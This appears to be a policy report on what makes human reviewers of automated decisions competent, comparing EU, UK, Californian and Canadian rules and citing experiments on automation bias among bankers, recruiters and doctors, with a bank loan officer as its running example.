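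As of December 2026, the Commission appears to have published no guidelines on deployers' duties. The July amendment expressly added these duties, set out in Article 26, to the subjects the guidelines must cover, but set no deadline for that part. A bank preparing for December 2027 therefore has no official guidance on how much its loan officers need to know or how many files they can properly review in a day.

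## How have regulators and standards bodies defined competence?

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act defines the competence that an overseer needs. The Dutch data protection authority and the EDPS have each published guidance that breaks that competence into specific abilities, and European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard on human oversight. This work makes it easier to check whether a loan officer is competent, although none of it binds a bank.

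### The parts of competence

Five abilities recur in the guidance and in Article 14 of the AI Act. A loan officer who oversees a credit scoring system, for example, has to know about lending, know where the system tends to go wrong, interpret its output, be aware of their own automation bias, and know when and how to override the system. People can easily have some of these abilities without the others. Someone with twenty years' experience in consumer credit may not know that the score underrates recent immigrants. A data scientist may know this but be unable to judge whether a self-employed applicant's accounts support the loan.

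The bank can test the officer's knowledge of lending by having the officer decide old files without the scores and asking an experienced colleague to assess the decisions. To test whether the officer knows the system's limits, it can ask which applicants the system scores too low and how often the scores are wrong. To test whether the officer can interpret a score, it can ask what 85.96% predicts and roughly how the score would change if an old default were removed from the record.

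Awareness of automation bias is harder to check, because an officer who can define the bias in a quiz may still not notice it in their own work. The bank would learn more by having the officer decide some cases before seeing the score, then looking at how often the officer changes a decision after seeing it and whether the file justifies the change.

Overriding the system takes some technical knowledge, such as where to find the form, but mostly it takes judgement about how much contrary evidence is enough. If the payslips contradict the income in the system, the officer should probably override. It is less clear whether a plausible explanation of an old default is enough. Without guidance from the bank, two officers who know the software equally well may treat the same applicant differently.

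None of these abilities gives the officer authority, time or support, which only the bank can provide. If the bank discovers that officers are confirming wrong refusals because they misread the score, a course may help. It won't help officers who understand the score but have only three minutes per file, and it will take up more of their time.

### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch authority released a draft guide, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), for consultation in March 2025 and published the final version that July. The draft has four chapters, on the human, technology and design, process, and governance, and the final version covers the same themes. Each chapter of the draft consists mainly of explanations and questions for the people who design or carry out a review process. The authority stressed that the draft was not a checklist, since some questions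 would not apply to every process.

The authority covers competence in the human chapter. It expects reviewers to have the knowledge and skills that the decision itself requires, and at least a general understanding of how the algorithm produces its results. It asks whether they have a basic knowledge of statistics, know which factors the algorithm takes into account, can see the data it used, and could make the decision without it. A bank might have to answer no to the last question if it hired inexperienced staff because it expected them to rely mainly on the score.

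A "general understanding" is a lower standard than the authority set in its 2024 advice on tax inspections, where it considered a decision solely automated if the official did not know precisely how the selection rule worked. The standards may differ because the advice answered a legal question about one kind of process, while the guide has to be useful to employers, insurers and lenders. But the authority enforces the GDPR, and an organisation that relied on the guide's lower standard could not be sure the authority would apply it.

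The authority accepts that one person may not be able to master both the subject and the algorithm for specialised decisions. It suggests that the people who decide cases work in a team with colleagues who can evaluate the system. Competence then belongs partly to the team. This is realistic for a bank with a few analysts and many loan officers, but it would help a loan applicant only if the officer could reach an analyst before sending a refusal.

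The governance chapter lists what reviewers should be taught, drawing partly on UK guidance. They should know which inputs matter most, how the output changes when certain variables change, which groups the algorithm may flag more often and how often it makes mistakes. They should also be able to give reasons for accepting an output, not only for rejecting it. This is useful because requiring reasons only for overrides makes it easier to agree with the system.

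The authority also warns of "algorithmic aversion", the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is known to be more accurate than people. An officer who overrode every low score would be independent of the system, but the bank would lend to many people who could not repay. To be competent, the officer must be able to tell wrong scores from right ones, and the authority's questions about the algorithm's typical mistakes are a sensible way to start.

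The process chapter covers workload and reviewers' authority. The regulator does not set a minimum time per case, because the time needed depends on the decision. It asks how many assessments reviewers make on an average day and whether they have to reach a daily minimum, and it recommends working through the process with them several times to estimate how long a decision takes. If the bank did this and found that a careful reading took twelve minutes, an officer could review only 40 files in an eight-hour day, and the target of 160 would be hard to defend.

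The questions about authority cover both formal powers and practical obstacles, including how often reviewers overrule the algorithm, how easy it is, and what happens to them if they do. In one of the regulator's examples, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that the system has linked it to the wrong person. The manager is competent enough to spot the mistake but cannot correct it, partly because nobody has ever shown them how to change the record.

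Training can also make reviewers less willing to intervene. The authority cites research on the Polish employment service, where a trainer who had helped to design the profiling tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Attendance records alone therefore do not show that training has prepared reviewers to intervene.

### What respondents criticised

Public bodies, companies, trade associations and academics commented on the draft. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises their responses without naming them. Several asked what legal status the guide would have. Others wanted the authority to explain the rest of Article 22, including what counts as a decision and when it significantly affects someone. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *Better decision-making with AI* (2025),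 the final guide does not answer those two questions, but the authority promised further work on significant effects.

Some respondents raised a more basic objection, that meaningful intervention is impossible if nobody can explain the data and the algorithm to the reviewer, as with machine learning systems that search for complex patterns. This is probably too strong, since a loan officer can find a wrong refusal by reading the applicant's payslips, even without understanding how the score was calculated. Respondents also asked whether organisations can make demands of outside developers or have to accept design choices that limit what their reviewers can do.

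Respondents also feared that organisations would shift responsibility to individual reviewers, although mistakes often result from wider choices about the system. They suggested dividing roles more clearly and training managers as well as reviewers. Training managers is a good idea because they set the targets. A manager who knows that the score is unreliable for short credit histories may be more willing to allow extra time for those files.

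The guide largely leaves the problem of proof to the organisation. In a separate exchange about its selection tools, the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) reported the authority's concern that meaningful intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet demonstrate that it did. A regulator that cannot tell which was the case will struggle to judge whether the officials were competent.

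### The EDPS and its mistaken assumptions

In September 2025 the EDPS listed twelve mistaken assumptions that organisations make about human oversight. Two are about the technology, seven are about how people and systems interact, and three are about how people behave. Several of the assumptions concern authority or motivation, but others show what a competent overseer needs to know.

One such assumption is that a system will refer unusual cases to a human. Systems often cannot detect when a case is beyond what they can handle, and even one that detects uncertainty may have no way to refer the case. For an applicant unlike anyone in the training data, the software may produce a score that looks as precise as any other, so the loan officer cannot treat the absence of a warning as a sign that the score is reliable.

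The EDPS also questions the assumption that explanations improve oversight. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case notes, some with recommendations from a machine learning system. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. For a loan officer, "refused because of short credit history" may correctly explain a low score but still be a poor reason to refuse this applicant. Interpreting an output therefore means judging whether its reasons are good, which requires knowledge of lending as well as of the software.

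The EDPS also argues that oversight cannot make up for a defective system. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. The providers had relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many lacked the time, the tools or a sufficient understanding of the system. They were presumably well qualified in medicine, but that was not enough to oversee the system.

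Overseers can only learn to check so much. The EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to make sure the machine is doing it well. Bainbridge concluded that the person can only judge whether the machine's decisions are "acceptable". Likewise, the loan officer cannot recalculate a score but can ask whether it fits the applicant's file, which is a narrower task and a more reasonable legal requirement.

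The EDPS says training should cover, at a minimum, the system's capabilities and limits, the actions and tools available to overseers, the purpose of their task and, where there is no objectively right answer, the criteria for a good decision. It should also include examples of the system's failures, because research suggests that direct exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias. The bank could show its officers past refusals based on another person's debt. This would probably teach them more than a general warning about over-reliance, although they might then look only for mistakes of that kind.

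The EDPS treats field expertise separately, as part of the overseer's profile. It suggests that only someone with the relevant expertise may be able to oversee a system that scores mortgage applicants or checks medical scans for disease. Organisations would thus recruit people who already have this expertise and teach them about the particular system. This is sensible, because a bank can explain its scoring model in a few days but cannot turn a newcomer into an experienced lender in that time.

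### The draft European standard

The EDPS called for standardised ways to measure how well human oversight works. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, may partly meet that need. The joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, is developing it. The draft contains terminology, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector. According to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body BSI, it is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft is therefore aimed more at providers than at deployers such as the bank.

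The table of contents of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the German standards institute DIN, begins with risk: what could go wrong, how quickly a person would have to react, and what to do if real-time intervention is technically impossible. It then divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Separate clauses cover the functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output, and the measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. The draft includes limits on the risk remaining for those measures, which could discourage a provider from building a poor system and relying on the deployer's staff to correct it.

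Several clauses concern competence, covering help in interpreting outputs, training material for overseers, and automation bias, which has one clause on awareness and another on testing. The testing clause is the most promising, since Article 14 mentions only awareness, but the two bias clauses together take up less than a page. The only heading about reviewers' competency concerns remote biometric identification, for which the AI Act expressly requires competent people to verify each match. For a loan officer, the headings indicate what the provider should supply, but none covers the qualifications the officer should have.

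The standard would be voluntary, but providers would have a strong reason to follow it. Article 40 of the AI Act requires authorities to presume that a high-risk system which conforms to a standard meets the legal requirements that standard covers, once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. If the software company had followed the clauses on oversight, an authority that still considered the system impossible to oversee would have to show why. An annex to the draft lists the requirements the standard is meant to cover.

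This presumption would not extend to the bank's duty to assign competent people, because Article 40 applies to the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and the deployer's duty is in Article 26(2). The bank could not prove its officers' competence by pointing to its software's certificate. The standard could still affect the bank indirectly. If the provider supplied training material that met the standard and the bank never used it, the bank would find it hard to argue that its officers had the necessary training.

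No one can rely on the draft yet. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to make the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation, one of these measures allows the two organisations to publish a standard without a final formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. This saves time but removes an opportunity to object to the text after the drafters have dealt with the comments.

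The first AI Act standard to reach the Official Journal, in October 2026, covered quality management (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). In late November the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more transparency in how AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters for human oversight because the experts who settle the clause on automation bias will in practice decide how much testing is enough, and refused applicants are unlikely to take part.

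### Which conditions can training supply?

The EDPS took its conditions for effective oversight from a philosophical account by Sterz and colleagues (2024), *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. On this account, oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to intervene in a way that reduces the risk. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise the risk and deal with it. Self-control means being in command of one's own actions, which someone exhausted or drunk may lack. Fitting intentions are those appropriate to the role, so an overseer unwilling to make the effort to prevent harm would lack them.

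The EDPS replaced self-control with "agency", which it explained as being able to override the system when appropriate. A person can have either one without the other. A loan officer whose manager forbids overrides lacks agency in this sense but may have full self-control, while an officer at the end of a ten-hour shift may be free to override the system but too tired to concentrate. The EDPS discusses distraction elsewhere, citing the safety driver of an Uber test car who was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. But an organisation guided only by the EDPS's four conditions could overlook fatigue.

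Training contributes most to epistemic access. It can teach the officer about lending, the score's weaknesses and what its output means, but it cannot provide the applicant's payslips or the reasons for a score when the credit agency keeps them secret. It also cannot give the officer more time. The account does not treat time separately, but time directly affects epistemic access, because an officer who has no time to open the file does not know what is in it.

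Training can do little to give an officer causal power beyond teaching them to use the override form. If there is no form, or a manager reverses every override, the officer still cannot change the decision. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on responsibility for a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice also felt less knowledgeable than those who had one. This does not show that they knew less, but it suggests that a bank that takes away its officers' authority may also weaken their confidence in what they know.

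Self-control depends mostly on working hours, breaks and the pace of work. Automation bias is difficult to classify. An officer may know that the score is unreliable for recent arrivals, want to treat them fairly, be wide awake, and still give the score too much weight without noticing. One could say that this officer lacks epistemic access because they fail to recognise the risk. But then the bank could not judge epistemic access from an officer's training or knowledge, and would have to test their performance. The account is therefore more useful for finding out why oversight fails than for certifying in advance that it will succeed.

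Fitting intentions can only partly be taught. A course can explain what a wrong refusal does to an applicant, but it will not outweigh a bonus for speed. The work itself also affects motivation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Among other things, participants wanted a clearer idea of their responsibilities and a way to contribute meaningfully.

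These participants knew their subjects, but that did not prepare them to oversee a system that graded faster than they could read. They had to decide which answers to check, and they felt better about strategies such as looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops were small and did not measure whether these strategies caught more errors. Still, choosing which cases to check is a separate skill, and a loan officer with 160 files would need it more than most overseers. The Dutch guidance and the EDPS say little about how to teach it.

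The table compares the main demands on the overseer with what the organisation or provider has to supply.

| Source | Knowledge and skills of the overseer | What others must supply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 29 Working Party | Competence to change the decision | Authority | Regulators' interpretation of the GDPR |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Understanding of limits, interpretation, awareness of automation bias, ability to override | Suitable system design, training, authority, support | Law, applies to credit scoring from December 2027 |
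| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Subject knowledge, basic statistics, general understanding of the algorithm and its errors | Time, freedom to overrule, support, training | Practical guidance |
| EDPS | Field expertise, knowledge of the system and its failures, fitting intentions | Time, means to intervene, information, fair working conditions | Practical guidance |
| prEN 18229-3 | Competency of reviewers for biometric matches | Training material, help with interpretation, override functions, tests for automation bias | Draft standard, mainly for providers |
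| Sterz and colleagues | Epistemic access, self-control, fitting intentions | Causal power | Philosophical account |

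## How do other laws write the requirement?

EU regulators had to derive the need for a competent reviewer from a single word in Article 22 of the GDPR, "solely". Other lawmakers have stated it explicitly, in different ways. The UK and California define what human involvement counts. The EU's directive on platform work regulates whom companies appoint as overseers and protects those people from punishment for doing the job. Canada's federal government bases the required human involvement on the harm a system could do. Some of these rules do not cover banks, but the loan officer example is still a good way to test their wording.

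### The UK's definition

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A British bank therefore cannot argue that a token human step takes a refusal outside the rules.

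The statute requires only that anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes credit scoring. It does not explain what makes involvement meaningful.

The same Act made automation easier. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British bank can now refuse loans automatically without showing that this is necessary for a contract or that the applicant explicitly consented. Tighter conditions apply if the decision uses especially sensitive data, which could include trade union payments shown on a bank statement. Otherwise the bank mainly has to inform applicants about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The bank no longer needs a token signature to make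 such a refusal look lawful, but one could still help it avoid these safeguards.

Article 22D lets ministers declare, with Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. They could declare that a review is not meaningful if the reviewer has less than ten minutes per loan application. They could also declare that a qualified credit officer's signature is always enough, which would make it legal for the officer to sign without properly reviewing the application.

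The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The loan officer who clicks through 160 files a day has that opportunity with each file, so under this test every refusal would count as a human decision. Parliament put both formulas into the same section of the Act, so the general rule's "meaningful human involvement" presumably requires more than an unused opportunity.

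### The Information Commissioner's draft

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interpreted the new definition in draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says the human should review the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also take the relevant data into account and be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks".

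The loan officer would need to know that the score underrates people with short credit histories, because that is one of its limitations. The requirement to understand the system's "logic" is vaguer. An officer probably meets it by knowing which factors matter most, but may not if they see only a number from a credit agency. The law firm Slaughter and May says the draft puts more emphasis on the reviewer's capacity than earlier guidance did.

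The draft also covers conduct. Reviewers should apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The credit-risk manager who reads fifty files a month may supervise the system well, but the thousands of refusals the manager never opens remain solely automated. The human must also act before the bank applies the decision to the applicant, and the bank should record how the human was involved.

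One of the ICO's examples is less demanding than its criteria. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager issues a warning "following a review of that data". The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. But a manager who looks only at the clocking-in data can confirm that the employee arrived at half past nine without discovering that a supervisor had moved the shift to ten. A bank could cite the example to defend an officer who checks only that the score was 85.96%.

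None of the five criteria concerns the reviewer's willingness to disagree, which the ICO had addressed in 2019. According to Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding a system. It also wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the output and could not show that they had genuinely assessed it.

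The consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in the year, but the ICO appears not to have published it by early December. The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

The ICO already has evidence that organisations misjudge how involved their reviewers are. It spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who recruit with automated tools were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", as quoted by the legal directory Chambers. The law firm blog Inside Privacy reports that many of these employers had described their tools as decision support. These findings show how easily an organisation can honestly believe that its reviewers are involved, and the new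 law still leaves the initial judgement to the organisation. All the conversations took place before the new definition applied, so they are not evidence that it has failed.

### California's three conditions

California defines human involvement in more detail. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Thompson Coburn's *California’s 2026 CCPA Regulations*. Businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must comply with the rules on that technology from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

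The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition, under which a business substantially replaces a human if it uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". For a human to be involved, the reviewer must meet three conditions:

- know how to "interpret and use" the output to make the decision;
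- "review and analyze" the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

For the loan officer, the second condition is the hardest to meet. An officer who never opens the file has analysed at most the score. Even a well-trained officer fails if they cannot open the database to read the payslips. The regulations set no minimum time, but three minutes per file would rarely be enough.

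The competence condition is easier to meet. An officer who knows that 85.96% is a forecast of repayment, and that the bank normally refuses below 90%, can arguably interpret and use the score. Unlike the ICO's draft, the definition does not expressly require the officer to know which applicants the score underrates. One could argue that nobody can interpret a score properly without knowing when it is misleading, but a bank would prefer the narrower reading.

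The third condition ties the officer's authority to their analysis. An officer who may override a refusal only when the software has flagged the case as borderline cannot act on what they find in the other files. The same is true if a manager has to approve each override and never does. National Law Review expects the job to fall to fairly senior people in practice. That would help with authority, but a senior manager may have even less time to read files.

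A business that meets all three conditions avoids the rules on automated decisions. The law firm Littler tells employers that they can thereby remove a tool "from the ADMT regulations entirely". As under the GDPR, the business judges for itself whether its reviewers are good enough. The CPPA narrowed the scope of the rules in May 2025, after broad criticism of an earlier draft.

If the technology does replace human decision-making, the person affected may be able to appeal to a human reviewer. That reviewer must also know how to interpret the output and have authority to change the decision. According to National Law Review, the reviewer must consider relevant information that the person supplies, but "may" consider other sources. If the applicant who moved to the country last year appealed, the reviewer would have to read the foreign bank statements they sent, but would not have to look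 for a salary record in the bank's own database. An officer relying on the three conditions before the decision would have to analyse that record.

Most of this would not apply to a real Californian bank, because the state's privacy law largely exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers. The definition matters more to employers.

### Protecting the overseer of platform work

The loan officer who overrides a refusal takes a personal risk, and neither the UK nor the Californian definition reduces it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, reduces this risk for overseers at companies such as Uber and Glovo. It does not protect bank employees because it applies only to "digital labour platforms", which organise paid work through apps or websites.

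Article 10(2) requires platforms to provide "sufficient human resources" for effective oversight. The overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority, "including for overriding automated decisions". These requirements resemble the staffing duty in Article 26(2) of the AI Act, but usefully add the reference to human resources. If the loan officer's bank were a platform, it would have to explain why one officer for every 160 files a day was sufficient. The directive sets no ratio, but a regulator could challenge the workload directly.

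The same paragraph protects overseers from dismissal, disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions. Under such a rule, the bank could not lawfully dismiss the officer for approving a loan against the software's recommendation after properly reviewing the file. It probably could not cut the officer's bonus for that either.

It would be harder to protect the officer from a speed target. An officer who reads every file carefully might finish 40 in a day when colleagues finish 160. If the bank dismissed the officer for low output, it could deny that the overrides influenced its decision. Under Article 23 of the directive, if a driver or courier shows facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for asserting their rights, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. The Article does not extend this help to overseers, who have to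 rely on national rules of evidence.

Protecting overseers from punishment for overrides also helps only those who want to use their judgement. It might have helped a Robodebt employee who hesitated to stop a wrong debt notice because they feared a manager, but it would have done little for a colleague who had stopped looking at the notices and so had no overrides to be punished for.

Article 10(5) of the directive separately requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This would have ruled out openly automatic deactivation in the Amsterdam driver cases, but the article does not describe the human or how they must decide. The competence requirement and the protection from reprisal apply to people charged with "oversight and evaluation". A platform could argue that an employee who merely confirms deactivations is not one of them. Accepting that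 argument would undermine the directive's purpose. National legislators could exclude it by requiring the same qualifications of people who take account decisions and giving them the same protection.

Drivers also have more ways to find out about a poor review. A platform must give written reasons for a deactivation by the day it takes effect. The driver can discuss the facts with a competent contact person and request a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. A driver whom the software flagged for a detour could explain that the police had closed the road. A court can order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, such as the reviewer's notes on the file or the record of when the reviewer opened it.

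Many of these rights cover decisions that a system either takes or merely supports, whether or not a human was meaningfully involved. The driver can therefore obtain an explanation without proving that the human review was not meaningful, and the platform cannot avoid giving one by adding a token reviewer.

Data protection authorities enforce the oversight rules where they concern data protection, with fines up to the GDPR's higher limit. Punishing an overseer seems closer to an employment law matter, so it is less clear which authority would act on it.

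### A right that most countries have not yet introduced

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), which cites EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had introduced parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not yet published a draft.

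A directive binds governments, and individuals generally cannot enforce it against a private company until national law incorporates it. An overseer at a platform in Berlin therefore cannot yet rely on Article 10(2) if the company dismisses them for overriding the software. In September 2026 the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, asked the federal government to present a bill. Eurofound (2026), an EU agency for living and working conditions, reports that the government has no current plans to extend the rules beyond platform work, so German loan officers would still lack this protection.

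The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing the whistleblower protection directive. Such a fine goes to the EU budget and does not help an overseer who has already lost their job.

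### Canada's graded scale

Canada's federal government varies the requirement with the stakes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal institutions, so it would cover the loan officer only if they worked for one, for example in a government lending programme. The directive applies even where "an officer makes the final decision", according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

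Before using a system, a department must determine the system's impact level by completing the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The level determines how much human involvement, training and outside review the department must provide. Under the 2023 version of the directive, the software may decide alone at the two lower of the four levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones.

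Training requirements follow the same scale. AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, an unofficial copy of the 2023 text, shows that employees must learn enough about a system's design, function and implementation to "review, explain and oversee its operations". This describes competence well because an officer who can explain a low score is more likely to notice when its reasons do not fit the applicant. At the highest level, the department must repeat the training and be able to verify that employees completed it, but an officer who completes every course could still approve each refusal without reading it.

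The grading makes sense if careful reviewers are scarce. A department that has to review every minor decision may leave its staff no time to read the important ones. If it lets software handle routine address changes, its officers can spend longer on loan refusals.

But the result depends on the questionnaire, which the department fills in itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says that a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. On a question about risk, a low score presumably means low risk, so a department that has not investigated how often its lending software is wrong could get a lower level than one that has. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out changes proposed in November 2024, so details of the scale may have changed since the 2023 version.

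### Which technique leaves the least room?

On paper, a definition that includes the reviewer's conduct leaves the least room for token review, and California's is the clearest. Under it, a loan officer who confirms a refusal without opening the file is not involved in the decision, even if they are fully trained, have complete authority and fear no reprisal, because they have not analysed the relevant information. The ICO's criteria lead to the same result, but they are still a draft, and the British statute itself uses only the word "meaningful".

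This officer could pass under the other techniques. A staffing duty requires competence, training and authority, and the officer has all three. A platform might breach the duty to provide sufficient human resources if it gave its overseers too little time, but not if this officer had plenty of time and ignored the file anyway. Under Canada's scale, it could be enough that a human made the final decision after completing the required training. Protection from reprisal is irrelevant, since the officer did nothing the employer would want to punish.

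California's definition has its own serious weakness because it decides only whether other rules apply. A business that admits its human review doesn't meet the definition may keep using that review if it gives people the notices and rights required for automated decisions. If the business wrongly believes its review qualifies, people don't receive those notices and rights until someone discovers the mistake. The Platform Work Directive and the Canadian directive avoid this problem because they also apply to systems that only support a human decision.

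A stricter law would make California's second condition a duty wherever a human is supposed to decide, whether the software decides or only recommends. It would also protect reviewers who override the score. None of these laws includes both the duty and the protection. Without the protection, an officer who analyses every file but expects to lose a bonus for overriding the score may meet all three Californian conditions and still confirm a refusal they think is wrong.

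## Do competent, trained reviewers catch the system's errors?

In experiments, competent reviewers catch some of a system's errors but accept many others, even after training and explicit warnings. They also reject some correct outputs, and these rejections do more damage as systems become more accurate. The most useful recent experiments involve bankers, recruiters and doctors whom an employer could plausibly present as competent overseers.

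### Bankers and recruiters with biased advice

The experiment closest to the loan officer's work comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people. In the banking version, they had received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to return. A banker's pay depended on how much one of the chosen applicants returned.

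A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI system that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest from a "fair" system that ignored both. The researchers told the professionals with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Those who decided without a system somewhat favoured women over otherwise similar men. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also shifted choices against Italians.

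Even when the system clearly preferred one applicant, these people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they were not rubber-stamping its advice. They rejected enough good advice that most of them would have earned significantly more by following either system every time. They still followed enough biased advice to discriminate. Someone who looked only at how often they disagreed with the system would have thought their review was working well.

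The experiment has an important limit as a test of real review. The professionals saw only six characteristics of each applicant, the same six that the generic system used. They could not check payslips or phone anyone, so they had little chance of discovering anything the system had missed. A loan officer with a full file and enough time might do better.

### Doctors with AI training

Two randomised trials in Pakistan tested doctors who had already taken a course on AI. In the first, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. Doctors who could consult a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, while doctors with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Those who could use the model took no more time. But the model on its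 own scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who consulted it.

The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested what happens when the advice is wrong. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors received sound recommendations. For the other half, the recommendations in three of the six cases contained deliberate errors that a reviewer should notice.

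The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% and those given advice with seeded errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice, so the errors probably did more harm in the other three than the averages show.

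Twenty hours of training would be generous for a bank's loan officers, and a regulator would probably accept it as evidence of competence. The trial shows that such a course does not make people immune to wrong advice. It does not show whether the course helped, because there was no untrained group to compare the doctors with.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites another medical experiment as proof that the AI Act's provision on automation bias cannot prevent the bias. Forty clinicians looked for ruptured knee ligaments on 200 MRI scans, once with AI advice and once without, two weeks apart. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI advice. In those cases, the clinician was right without the AI but wrong when shown its mistaken diagnosis.

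That percentage makes the result sound worse than it was. Overall accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. In 8,000 readings, the advice corrected a clinician's mistake 833 times and misled a clinician 132 times. Because the AI helped clinicians avoid most other errors, those caused by its advice made up a large share of the few that remained. The study is good evidence that automation bias affects trained people, but it doesn't show that they would be better off without the AI.

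### What each kind of preparation changes

People with experience in the field are less easily misled by wrong advice. In the knee study, the AI misled each sports medicine specialist 1.6 times on average over the 200 scans, compared with 3.1 times for trainees and 4.5 times for orthopaedic clinicians without sports medicine training. This last group also gained the most from the AI, improving from 79.0% to 95.5%, while the specialists already scored 96.5% on their own. A bank can expect experienced lenders to let fewer wrong scores through, but the study included only nine specialists.

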